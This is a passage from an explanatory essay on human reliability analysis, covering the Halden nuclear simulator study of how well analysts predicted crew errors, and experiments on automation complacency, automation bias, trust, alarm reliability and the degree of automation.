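Crews that "failed" were often only late. Every crew eventually isolated the damaged generator in both versions, and the seven crews that failed the complex version did so by missing the deadline. (The NRC's executive summary lists all 14 crews as successful in the easy version, but its detailed results include one that exceeded the time limit.) The experimenters based some deadlines on what trainers expected of a good crew, because they needed failures that they could clearly observe. The failure rates therefore don't show how often a real accident would damage a reactor.

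The leaking valve shows how much one indicator can matter. After lowering the pressure, the crews closed a relief valve, but it stuck slightly open and kept leaking. They then had five minutes to stop the leak by closing a second valve. All seven crews whose display correctly showed the relief valve as open did this in time, but none of the seven whose display wrongly showed it as closed did. Those crews had moved on to other steps in the procedure, and clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes.

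The faulty gauges misled the crews almost as effectively. Simulator problems left only ten usable runs for this accident, and in seven of them the crew started bleed and feed after the generators had dried out. Two of these crews had suspected the gauges but were busy trying to restore the normal water supply. Three read the current levels without displaying the trends, which would have shown that the readings for two generators had inexplicably stopped falling. The other two displayed the trends but still missed the problem.

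Of the three crews that succeeded, two had accidentally raised the reactor's pressure, which gave them the other reason to start bleed and feed. The third worked out that the gauges were wrong, but it had extra time because it had been slow at an earlier step. An expert observer rated that crew's performance 1 out of 5 because it waited too long after spotting the fault. Analysts could easily have predicted the success rate correctly while being wrong about how crews would succeed.

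The conditions also made the job harder than usual. Halden's simulator uses screens, while the crews' own control room has conventional panels, although the crews trained on the simulator first. Each crew had only three people, fewer than in a real emergency, and covering the missing operator's duties left less time to watch the water levels.

### How close the predictions came

The analysts disagreed widely. Even after the NRC removed the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the remaining estimates for a single task differed by up to a factor of 100 in the broken-tube accident and by a factor of about 10, or slightly more, in the lost-water accident.

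The smaller disagreement in the second accident may partly reflect learning. Before predicting it, the analysts had attended a workshop where they saw some of the broken-tube results and discussed how the crews worked. Forester, Dang and colleagues report in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* that the ATHEANA team used this feedback to calibrate its predictions. The team's estimated error probabilities had mostly matched the results of the first accident poorly, but matched those of the second very closely. This is encouraging for a plant that can observe its own crews, but it is weaker evidence of how well ATHEANA would work for unfamiliar crews.

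Many of the estimates for the hardest tasks were too low. One team using ASEP estimated an HEP of 0.025 for the task with the leaking valve shown as closed. If that were right, and the crews failed independently, the chance of all seven failing would be 0.025⁷, or about six in a trillion. A team that combined ASEP with THERP estimated an HEP of 0.02 for isolating the generator in the complex version, where half the crews failed.

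Both teams had assumed that the crews had nothing left to diagnose once they were following the right emergency procedure, which in effect gave diagnosis a failure probability of zero. But the crews still had to interpret readings, choose between goals and decide whether a step applied. The NRC concluded that analysts should always examine this kind of thinking, even when the crew has a procedure. In other cases the analysts correctly identified what would cause trouble but did not raise their HEPs to match.

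Some predictions were too pessimistic. The seven crews that started bleed and feed too late all did so within the next 25 minutes, the study's estimate of the time left before core damage, although one did so with only a minute left. Many analysts had set the HEP for this second chance too high because they assumed that a crew that had already failed would probably fail again. They gave too little weight to the new information crews would have once the generators were dry. The level trends then became flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges easier to spot. A team using PANAME, a French method, calculated failure probabilities of 1 in the complex version of this accident.

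No method was consistently cautious. The method that gave the highest HEP for one task could give one of the lowest for another. But regulators often assume that a simple method such as SPAR-H or ASEP is cautious, and may use it to decide which tasks don't need a closer look. The tasks it wrongly screens out could be the most dangerous.

The predictions were still informative. The combined HEPs put the four hardest broken-tube tasks in the same order as their observed difficulty. The analysts did not clearly separate the easier tasks, but the crews' results also differed little between some of them. In the lost-water accident, the analysts correctly expected more trouble in the complex version, and most gave the hardest task an HEP above 0.1. Individual teams predicted less accurately than the group, especially in the broken-tube accident, where many ranked the tasks incorrectly. A plant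 normally relies on one analysis, so the success of 14 combined is only partly reassuring.

Analysts often predicted what would go wrong better than how often it would. The MERMOS team's stories about the harder tasks contained many of the elements that the experimenters later saw, and how they combined to produce failures. But the team's human error probabilities differed too little between easy and hard tasks, and ranking the tasks by those probabilities didn't match their observed difficulty very well. More generally, richer stories did not reliably lead to better probabilities.

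### What 14 crews can show

The experiment was much better at exposing HEPs that were too low for hard tasks than at checking HEPs for easy ones. To estimate the true failure rate, the NRC used Bayesian updating, which starts with a wide range of possible rates and narrows it as results come in. For the lost-water accident it used a standard starting assumption under which the average estimate after *x* failures in *n* attempts is

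(*x* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

Seven failures in ten attempts give an average estimate of 0.68, and the upper end of the 90 per cent range is only about twice the lower end. No failures in 14 attempts give an average of 0.03, but the range runs from 0.0001 to 0.13.

The upper figure is compatible with no crew failing. If each crew had a 13 per cent chance of failing, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance that all 14 succeeded. If the true rate were 0.0001, 14 successes would be almost certain. The result is therefore consistent with both a task that crews fail once in eight attempts and one that they fail once in 10,000. In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, a presentation from the Halden project, Bye (2018) likewise describes seven failures out of seven as good evidence and 14 successes out of 14 as weak evidence.

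Nearly all the HEPs for the easier broken-tube tasks fell within the range that the data allowed. This is weak support for the methods, because two analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000 and both fall within that range. The NRC therefore gave more weight to whether analysts ranked the tasks correctly and identified the right causes. The rarity of failures limits every model of this kind, not only HRA.

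### Analysts or methods?

When two teams disagree, the cause may be the method or the people using it. The Halden study usually could not separate these causes, because SPAR-H was the only method that two teams used. The SPAR-H team from the NRC was optimistic about the hardest tasks, but the one from Idaho National Laboratory was not.

Their choices show how this could happen. The NRC team treated most tasks as pure action, which has a starting error probability of 0.001. In the lost-water accident, the Idaho team included both diagnosis and action in every task, which raises the starting probability to 0.011. The NRC team counted misleading instruments as complexity, whereas the Idaho team counted them as poor ergonomics, for which the multiplier can be 50. With the illustrative complexity multiplier of 5 from earlier, the same faulty gauge could produce an HEP of 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 or,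 from diagnosis alone, 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. These figures are not the teams' own results. SPAR-H's guidance offered support for both sets of choices.

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up study in the United States that addressed this problem. It compared nine teams of analysts, with two teams using each of four methods and one using a hybrid. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview its trainers. Four crews of five operators each then worked through accidents on the plant's own simulator. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two.

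Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, except that some reversed the two hardest. For most tasks, teams using the same method gave HEPs within about a factor of ten of each other, although SPAR-H was less consistent. This is less disagreement than the Halden results might have suggested, but it is still as large as the difference between the two invented analysts in the SPAR-H example. Many teams again underestimated the hardest task. All the teams correctly identified the easiest one, a broken tube with no complications, but a couple gave it a much lower HEP than the rest, so analysts apparently don't agree on how often a crew fails when conditions are good.

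Liao and colleagues traced much of the variation within a method to decisions its guidance left open. Analysts had to decide which procedure steps to include when estimating how long a task would take, and whether to assume a crew would correct its own mistakes. In methods like ASEP, a small change in the estimated time can greatly change the HEP. Differences in how analysts interviewed trainers added to the variation. Some asked trainers whether operators would take a particular action, while others talked through the whole procedure with them, which seemed to give a better understanding of the accident. Relying too heavily on a trainer's opinion sometimes made the predictions worse.

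The overall improvement has several possible explanations. The analysts had gathered information at the plant, many already knew the Halden results, and US analysts may understand US crews better. Because these conditions all changed at once, the study can't show how much a plant visit helps. Four crews are also too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

### The dispute over error probabilities

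Some critics think the main problem is the idea of an error probability, which better guidance won't fix. Erik Hollnagel, co-author of *The ironies of 'human factors'*, has long argued that what people do depends so much on the situation that it makes little sense to give a task a basic error rate and then adjust it. On this view, an analyst should concentrate on identifying the situations that would make a crew lose control.

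The leaking valve results support Hollnagel's emphasis on context, since changing one indicator raised the failures from none out of seven to all seven. A single error rate for "shut off a leaking valve" would therefore not be very useful. But an analyst can include the false indicator in the task definition and estimate a probability for that situation. As a group, the analysts gave the version with the false indicator the highest HEPs, so context didn't make the result completely unpredictable.

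Hollnagel's own method, CREAM, also produces probabilities and was included in the Halden study. Forester and colleagues thought its greatest strength was helping analysts anticipate kinds of error that other methods might overlook. Much of this advantage disappeared when analysts assigned HEPs to the errors, because choosing the dominant type of error was subjective and many of the starting probabilities were very similar. Similarly, MERMOS was better at producing stories of how errors could happen than at estimating their probabilities.

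HRA can often be useful without exact probabilities if an individual team can rank tasks reliably, but many teams failed to do so at Halden. The NRC notes that many risk assessments need only relative values, which show which human failures deserve attention first. It attributes the methods' limitations to a lack of robustness rather than poor overall validity. However, a plant deciding whether to spend money on training the crew or replacing a pump needs more than a ranking of human errors, because it must compare the probability of a human error with that of an equipment failure.

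The case for the qualitative findings is stronger. If an analyst realises that the crew will wait for a faulty gauge to reach 12 per cent, the plant can change the procedure or train crews to check the trends. The finding is useful whether the human error probability is 0.1 or 0.7.

The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, responded to the disagreements by developing IDHEAS, which was meant to combine the detailed analysis of the story-based methods with a more structured way of calculating probabilities. Ujita's *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* compared IDHEAS with THERP and an EPRI method on examples from two types of Japanese reactor, and the three methods again produced different HEPs. This suggests that the newer method hasn't removed the disagreement, though the comparison doesn't show which method was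 the most accurate.

More data from simulators could help settle some of these questions. Halden's results have gone into SACADA, an NRC database of crew performance. Halden researchers have also begun to test very short tasks, such as checking a single reading, which they can repeat often enough to estimate basic error rates. Bye concluded that data could not replace HRA methods, except perhaps in well-defined situations. Failure rates are hard to estimate from simulator runs for emergency tasks that crews rarely fail. It takes about 300 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. Between 2002 and 2018, Halden collected a little over 250 simulator runs, spread over more than 30 scenarios.

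## When do people stop checking an automated system?

Researchers can get around this shortage of failures by giving people a simpler job and making the automation fail on purpose. The participants are often students, and nobody is hurt if they miss a failure. But the researcher controls when and how often the automation fails, and can compare groups that differ in only one respect.

### The founding experiments

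In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

An automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Having other work to do therefore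 seemed to matter as much as the automation itself.

This comparison doesn't show whether people would have done better without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that tested this, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

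The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3 per cent. (The study's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but an average of 2.44 misses works out to 59 per cent.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, or 65 per cent.

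Too much faith in the aid is not a good explanation for these errors. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but the students who used it estimated, on average, that it announced about 81 per cent. They missed events even though they thought the aid failed to announce nearly one in five.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, it raised the students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points. On the other 12, it lowered their accuracy by about 52 points. If these two effects stayed the same for a less reliable aid, and every event mattered equally, the aid would do more harm than good once its reliability fell below about 80 per cent:

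0.13 × *r* = 0.52 × (1 − *r*), so *r* = 0.8

The effects probably wouldn't stay the same, because people might check a worse aid more often. And in a real cockpit, one missed warning can matter more than many correct responses to routine events. But the calculation shows why a high rate of missed failures doesn't by itself mean people would be better off without the automation.

### Why people check less over time

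Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both complacency and automation bias mainly by attention. In their account, a person with several tasks can't watch them all. The automated task seems to need the least attention, so the person looks at it less and spends the time on the manual tasks. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person gets more done, sees no penalty for skipping the checks, and checks even less.

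People stop checking because failures are rare. If one check in 1,000 would reveal a fault, then 999 of every 1,000 skipped checks save time and do no harm. When a skipped check does miss a fault, the person may learn nothing from it if the fault goes unnoticed. This can happen even if the person isn't lazy and hasn't decided that the automation is perfect.

The explanation fits the 1993 results well. Participants with no other task had no reason to look away. Those whose automation varied in reliability spent every other ten minutes with a routine that failed often, which probably reminded them to check. The explanation also covers people who follow wrong advice without looking at the other instruments, because they too have given the task too little attention.

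Looking at the instruments may not be enough to check an automated system. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline-type scenarios to pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on screens. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A researcher who only counts how often pilots look at a display would therefore miss some failures of attention.

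Other evidence suggests that people can stop paying attention even without a competing task. The University of California, Santa Barbara, describes an experiment by Schooler and Casner in which pilots had to monitor a flight and report when it crossed certain altitudes. They missed 25 per cent of the crossings. Interruptions caused some of the misses, but pilots who weren't interrupted said they were thinking about something unrelated up to half the times they were asked. Mackworth found something similar with his pointer and blank dial.

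Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that complacency occurs when tasks compete for attention makes a clearer prediction if it covers only tasks that an observer can see and count. They could also count daydreaming as a competing task, but if any stray thought counts, the claim becomes very hard to disprove. The 1993 experiment supports the narrower claim, though the pilots' results suggest that removing the other tasks won't always keep people attentive.

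### Experts, training and second crew members

Parasuraman and Manzey are pessimistic about the obvious remedies of giving the job to an expert, training people better or adding a second person. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

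A second experiment in Skitka's report tested several of these remedies at once on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. It used the same task, with six missing announcements and six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "co-pilot" helped to monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems. All the students were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map. One group was told that they must do so, and another also learned about the two kinds of error people make with automation and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

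None of this had a significant effect on missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six, or 31 per cent. Training did affect how often students followed wrong instructions. Those with the ordinary training followed 3.84 of the six, those told that they must verify followed 3.31, and those who learned about the errors followed 2.59. Only the last group differed significantly from the others. It followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than the group with ordinary training, so the review's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias is true only in the sense that training doesn't eliminate it.

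One possible reason for the difference is that when the aid gives a wrong instruction, people see a message that can remind them to apply what they have learned and check it. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears on the screen to remind them.

Pairs did no better than people working alone, which should worry anyone who relies on a second person as a safeguard. If each person missed 31 per cent of events independently, a pair would miss only about 10 per cent (0.31 × 0.31). The multiplication problems probably distracted the co-pilots, but people also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone.

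Making people responsible for the outcome might keep them checking, but when Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said that they felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as responsible. These results give an airline little reason to expect that telling pilots they are accountable will change how they check.

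### The first failure

The aid used by Skitka's first group of students made 12 errors in a little over an hour, or about one every six minutes. Many real operators work for years without seeing the automation fail. Wickens points out in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, slides from a 2021 talk, that a failure can happen 0.1 per cent of the time across all users and still never happen to the typical user. When it does happen to someone, it is a first failure, meaning the first error that person has encountered in a system that had worked correctly until then.

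In 2015, Wickens and colleagues used a simulated process plant to study what happens when automation fails for the first time. One group of participants diagnosed faults without help. The others had a decision aid that was right in every early trial. It made them faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then the aid unexpectedly failed, giving some participants no advice and others wrong advice.

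Both failures slowed participants, increased their workload and made them less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Both groups had the same experience of a perfect aid before it failed, so the difference must come from how it failed. People whose aid goes blank know they have to make the diagnosis themselves, while those given wrong advice have no such signal and may stop looking once they have an answer. The Halden crews whose display wrongly showed the leaking valve as closed had a similar problem.

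To predict how operators will cope when an aid fails, an engineer therefore has to specify how it fails. Switching the aid off in a simulator is an easy test, but operators will probably perform better in it than they would if the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis.

Studying first failures also takes many participants, because each person can have only one. If the true rate is near half, a researcher needs about 100 participants to estimate the share of people who miss a first failure to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The same 100 people could each respond to dozens of later failures, but those responses would not measure how often people miss the first one.

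Wickens suggests exposing operators to a failure during training, so that their first one doesn't happen in real use. He argues that people learn more robustly from experience than from description, which could explain why telling Skitka's students to verify the aid did so little. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the idea in 2008. People who had experienced rare failures in training later checked a decision aid's advice more thoroughly, but the researchers doubted that this training would be enough on its own.

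### Does complacency explain anything?

All of these experiments record failures that people missed, but a missed failure does not prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they check the automation less often than an ideal observer would. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for safety investigators, quotes them as saying that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

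An example shows why even an ideal observer can miss failures. Suppose an operator can make 90 checks an hour, divided between two displays. A fault on either display is visible for one minute, so checking a display once a minute catches all its faults. The unreliable display has nine times as many faults as the reliable one, and all faults are equally harmful.

The best strategy is to check the unreliable display every minute, which takes 60 checks an hour. The remaining 30 checks go to the reliable display, one every two minutes. An operator who does this catches every fault on the unreliable display and half of those on the reliable one, and so misses an average of 0.5 faults out of ten. An operator who divides the checks equally looks at each display every 80 seconds, catches 75 per cent (60/80) of the faults, and misses 2.5 out of ten. The first operator misses a fifth as many faults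 overall but is twice as likely to miss one on the reliable display.

Now suppose an investigator learns that someone missed a fault on the reliable display. An ideal operator would miss it 50 per cent of the time. A complacent operator who looks at that display only once every four minutes would miss it 75 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of operator are equally common, the probability that this one was complacent is

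0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60

so the missed fault has raised it only from 50 to 60 per cent. A record of how often the operator looked at the display would settle the matter much better.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) gives the ideal checking strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Unlike in the example above, the ideal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from earlier research and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency account would predict. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain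 the poor monitoring.

A more basic objection is that complacency only renames the behaviour it should explain. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses it as the main example of a "folk model", a common-sense idea that sounds like a scientific explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that folk models replace one label with another, can't be proved wrong, and spread to situations they don't fit. The explanation is circular when the missed fault is the only evidence of complacency, as it was with the fire warden.

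Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008, defending three other concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and that the concepts are distinct from how well a person performs. The second point matters most, because a state measured separately from performance can also fail to predict it. *The danger of losing situation awareness* disagreed, and argued that Parasuraman and Manzey's model is also circular because the model links complacency to attention and to a loss of situation awareness.

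The criticism of "complacency" applies much less to the experiments than to verdicts reached after an accident. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the number of tasks and the pattern of reliability, and these changes affected how many failures people detected. That result holds whether or not it is called complacency. Bahner and colleagues went further and recorded how much of the relevant information participants looked at before accepting the aid's advice, which measures checking even when nobody misses a failure.

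Accident investigators rarely have such a record, but they still use the word "complacency". Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of incidents involving track workers, which attributed 75 per cent of them partly to "complacency and over familiarity". Aerossurance warns that investigators may have used complacency as a convenient label. In a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along a line where trains were still running. The team members agreed that complacency was a factor, but it is more useful to know that they had done the same walk earlier that day without incident. No automation was involved, but the lack of consequences the first time seems to have encouraged them to repeat the risk, much as in Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

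### How many failures will people miss, and who will miss them?

The attentional account predicts the direction of effects reasonably well. An engineer can expect people to miss more failures if they have other tasks, if the automation behaves consistently, and if it has never failed before. But the account does not predict how many failures they will miss. Even Skitka's two experiments, which used the same software and similar students, gave different rates for missed events, 41 per cent in the first and 31 per cent in the second. The rates for following wrong advice under the ordinary training were almost identical, at 65 and 64 per cent, but both come from students in one laboratory.

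A computer simulation can make the account more precise. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) uses a network of simple connected units, loosely based on neurons, to simulate a person working with automation. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of occasionally handing control back to the person. But researchers already knew about these effects, so reproducing them doesn't show that the model could predict how often people would miss failures in a new cockpit or control room.

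People also differ a great deal in how often they follow wrong advice. Of the 39 students in Skitka's first experiment whose responses to wrong advice are on record, nine followed all six wrong instructions and one followed none. If every student had been equally likely, at 65 per cent, to follow each instruction, only about three would have followed all six. Some people are therefore consistently more likely than others to follow wrong advice, at least within an hour on one task.

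It is harder to identify in advance the people who will miss a failure. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this purpose, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which asks about attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines. Merritt and colleagues published a revised scale in 2019. People can fill in these questionnaires before anything fails, which avoids the circularity of calling people complacent because they missed a failure. But the scores are useful for this purpose only if they predict who will miss one.

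In Skitka's study, students who said that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, missed more events and followed wrong advice more often. The correlations were 0.44 for missed events, and 0.59 and 0.66 for following wrong advice (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). These are large for a questionnaire, but the students answered it after the task, when their answers could reflect what they had just done. A questionnaire completed beforehand would probably predict errors less well.

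Even a correlation of 0.44 would make the questionnaire a weak screening test. If questionnaire scores and missed events both follow a bell curve, a person who scores in the upper half on the questionnaire has about a 65 per cent chance of being in the upper half for missed events, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An employer who used the test to pick the more attentive half of its applicants would be wrong about roughly one in three of those it picked. This is to be expected if, as in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency results from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. For example, someone who checks carefully when monitoring is the only task may stop checking when they also have to steer an aircraft.

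## Do trust, reliability or the degree of automation predict reliance?

If complacency depends on the person, the situation and the automation together, predicting it requires many measurements. Designers would prefer a rule that needs only one, and researchers have proposed several. One is that people rely on a system as much as they trust it. Another is that people respond to an alarm as often as it is right. A third is that the more of a task a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails.

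### Trust and self-confidence

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance mainly when automation is too complex for people to understand fully. Someone who can't work out when a system will fail has to go by a general feeling about it. If that feeling matches what the system can do, the person should rely on the system about as much as is warranted. A designer who could measure trust beforehand might be able to predict misuse and disuse.

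Lee and Moray tested the idea in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control the plant by hand or leave parts of it to automation, and they rated their trust throughout the experiment. Lee and Moray used a time-series model in which trust depended partly on earlier trust and partly on recent faults and performance. Trust fell after a fault and took time to recover.

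Lee and Moray found that trust predicted behaviour better when they compared it with self-confidence. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to take over when the opposite was true. If two operators both rate their trust at 6 out of 10, but one rates her own skill at 4 and the other at 8, the first will probably leave the plant on automatic and the second will probably run it by hand. A questionnaire that measured only trust would miss this difference.

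In other settings, according to Wickens, the correlation between trust and dependence on automation is positive but often low. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would mean that trust accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in dependence.

According to Wickens, people ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and use automation they distrust if they are very busy or their employer requires it. He therefore warns against treating trust, which is easy to measure, as a substitute for measuring use. This suggests that trust will predict use best when people can choose whether to use the system and have time to do the task without it. That was roughly true in Lee and Moray's plant, but it is much less true for a busy nurse or a pilot following company procedures.

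Predictions based on people's beliefs about a system can even be the opposite of what happens. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how reliable their aid was but still relied on it too much.

### What an alarm's reliability leaves out

Reliability is easier to measure than trust because it is a property of the system. The "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm after too many false ones, suggests that responses should follow reliability, and some experiments have found that they match it fairly closely. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995 that most of their participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, responding to about half the alarms if half were true. A minority responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

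But a single figure for reliability combines two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Suppose that two alarms each monitor a machine through 100 periods, 20 of which contain a fault. The first catches all 20 faults but also rings falsely 10 times. The second never rings falsely but misses 10 faults. Both are right 90 per cent of the time, but people should respond to them very differently. When the first alarm rings, there is a 67 per cent chance of a fault, and when it is silent, there is never one. When the second rings, there is always a fault, but 11 per cent of its silent periods contain one.

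Meyer distinguishes between compliance and reliance. If the two were independent, with false alarms affecting only compliance and misses only reliance, a designer could choose the balance of errors according to which mattered more.

Experiments only partly support this independence. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had students do a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that tended to miss faults seemed to affect only reliance. An aid that tended to give false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more. This may be because false alarms are hard to overlook, whereas people may never find out about a miss. Someone who has noticed many false alarms may come to doubt the aid even when it gives no alarm. A model that treats compliance and reliance as independent would therefore underestimate the harm that false alarms do.

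Reliability is also a poor guide to what a particular alert requires a person to do, which seemed to make a large difference to whether pilots complied with TCAS.

### Is there a reliability threshold?

Designers also want to know how unreliable an aid can be before people would do better without it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, mentions a threshold of 75 per cent reliability. He was discussing tools that warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. These tools are 70 to 80 per cent reliable, and he says controllers still detect conflicts better with them than without.

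The break-even calculation for Skitka's students gave a similar figure of about 80 per cent. In general, if an aid improves performance by *b* when it is right and worsens it by *h* when it is wrong, it breaks even at a reliability of

*r* = *h* / (*b* + *h*)

A threshold of 75 per cent therefore means that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. This ratio may differ for another task. Suppose an aid raises a novice's accuracy by 30 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. The aid would break even if it were right 40 per cent of the time. An expert who rarely makes mistakes has less to gain. If the same aid raises the expert's accuracy by 3 points when it is right and lowers it by 27 when it is wrong, it would need to be right 90 per cent of the time to break even.

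Any threshold of reliability below which an aid makes people perform worse counts against the idea that people respond in proportion to reliability. People who completely ignored a bad aid would do about as well as people who had none, apart from the distraction, so people who do worse with a bad aid are probably still relying on it.

How the designer defines reliability also matters. The imaginary office fire alarm from earlier is right on 99 per cent of days, but about 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Its reliability is well above a 75 per cent threshold if measured across days, but well below it if measured across alarms. A threshold from experiments where faults are common can't be applied to an alarm for something that almost never happens.

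### The degree of automation

The degree of automation describes how much of a task the system does, which trust and reliability don't measure. It depends on both stage and level. The stage is the part of the task that the system helps with, which can be gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. The level is how much of the work the system does at that stage. In Wickens's example of aircraft collision avoidance, a display could show all the nearby traffic or, at a higher level, only the most threatening aircraft. At a later stage, the system could suggest "climb or turn left" or, at a higher level, order a climb.

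Under the proposed rule, a higher degree of automation makes people perform better while the system works and worse when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

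The meta-analysis did not combine effect sizes in the usual way, because few of the original papers reported them. Instead, it ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, with tied ranks if the difference in performance wasn't statistically significant. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. If performance improves at every step from manual control to low and then high automation, tau is 1. If only the highest degree is significantly better than the other two, tau is 0.82. The averages were:

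| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the rule's direction but don't measure how large the effects are. If two conditions differ significantly, their ranks are the same whether people took half a second or half a minute longer to deal with the failure. Small experiments also count as much as large ones. And because a non-significant difference counts as a tie, experiments with few participants tend to bring the average closer to zero even if the effect is real.

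The rule holds more consistently for the benefit while the automation works than for the harm after it fails. Twelve of the 16 experiments found the expected benefit, three found no relationship and one found the opposite. Only five of the nine experiments on performance after a failure found the expected harm. The results for workload were even less consistent. More automation reduced workload in six experiments, increased it in two and made no difference in four.

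The results looked much stronger in the six experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. The average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. The proposed explanation is that people who choose their own actions remember the state of the system better, so are better prepared to take over.

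Most of the six experiments didn't measure performance after a failure, and the average of −0.90 appears to come from only two that did, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Both experiments share authors with the meta-analysis. The boundary may well matter, but two experiments are too few to show how much, or whether it matters more than other steps up in automation.

In one experiment that shows this trade-off, students at Michigan steered a simulated robotic arm past hazards by hand, by following a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. The system worked perfectly in training and the first six trials. In the seventh, it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the hazard warning failed too. The autopilot had given the best performance until then, but it led to the worst performance after the failure. The guidance line helped less than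 the autopilot but did very little harm when it was wrong. The result supports the lumberjack effect, as Wickens says, but an early version of the same experiment was already among the 18 in the meta-analysis.

The degree of automation is also hard to use for prediction in practice, because some systems can't be ranked by it. A system that diagnoses a fault and chooses the remedy is more automated than one that only diagnoses it. But it isn't clear whether a fully automatic diagnosis is more or less automation than a short list of suggested remedies. None of the 18 experiments made that kind of comparison.

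### The tests with professionals

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the other four. Performance while the automation worked improved in one, got worse in another and didn't change in the remaining two. Only one of the four had measured performance after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found no relationship with the degree of automation. So the half of the rule that matters most for safety had been tested only once on anyone but students, and the test didn't support it. (The 20 controllers did somewhat worse with the failing aid than without it, but the difference could have been chance, so the meta-analysis treated it as a tie.)

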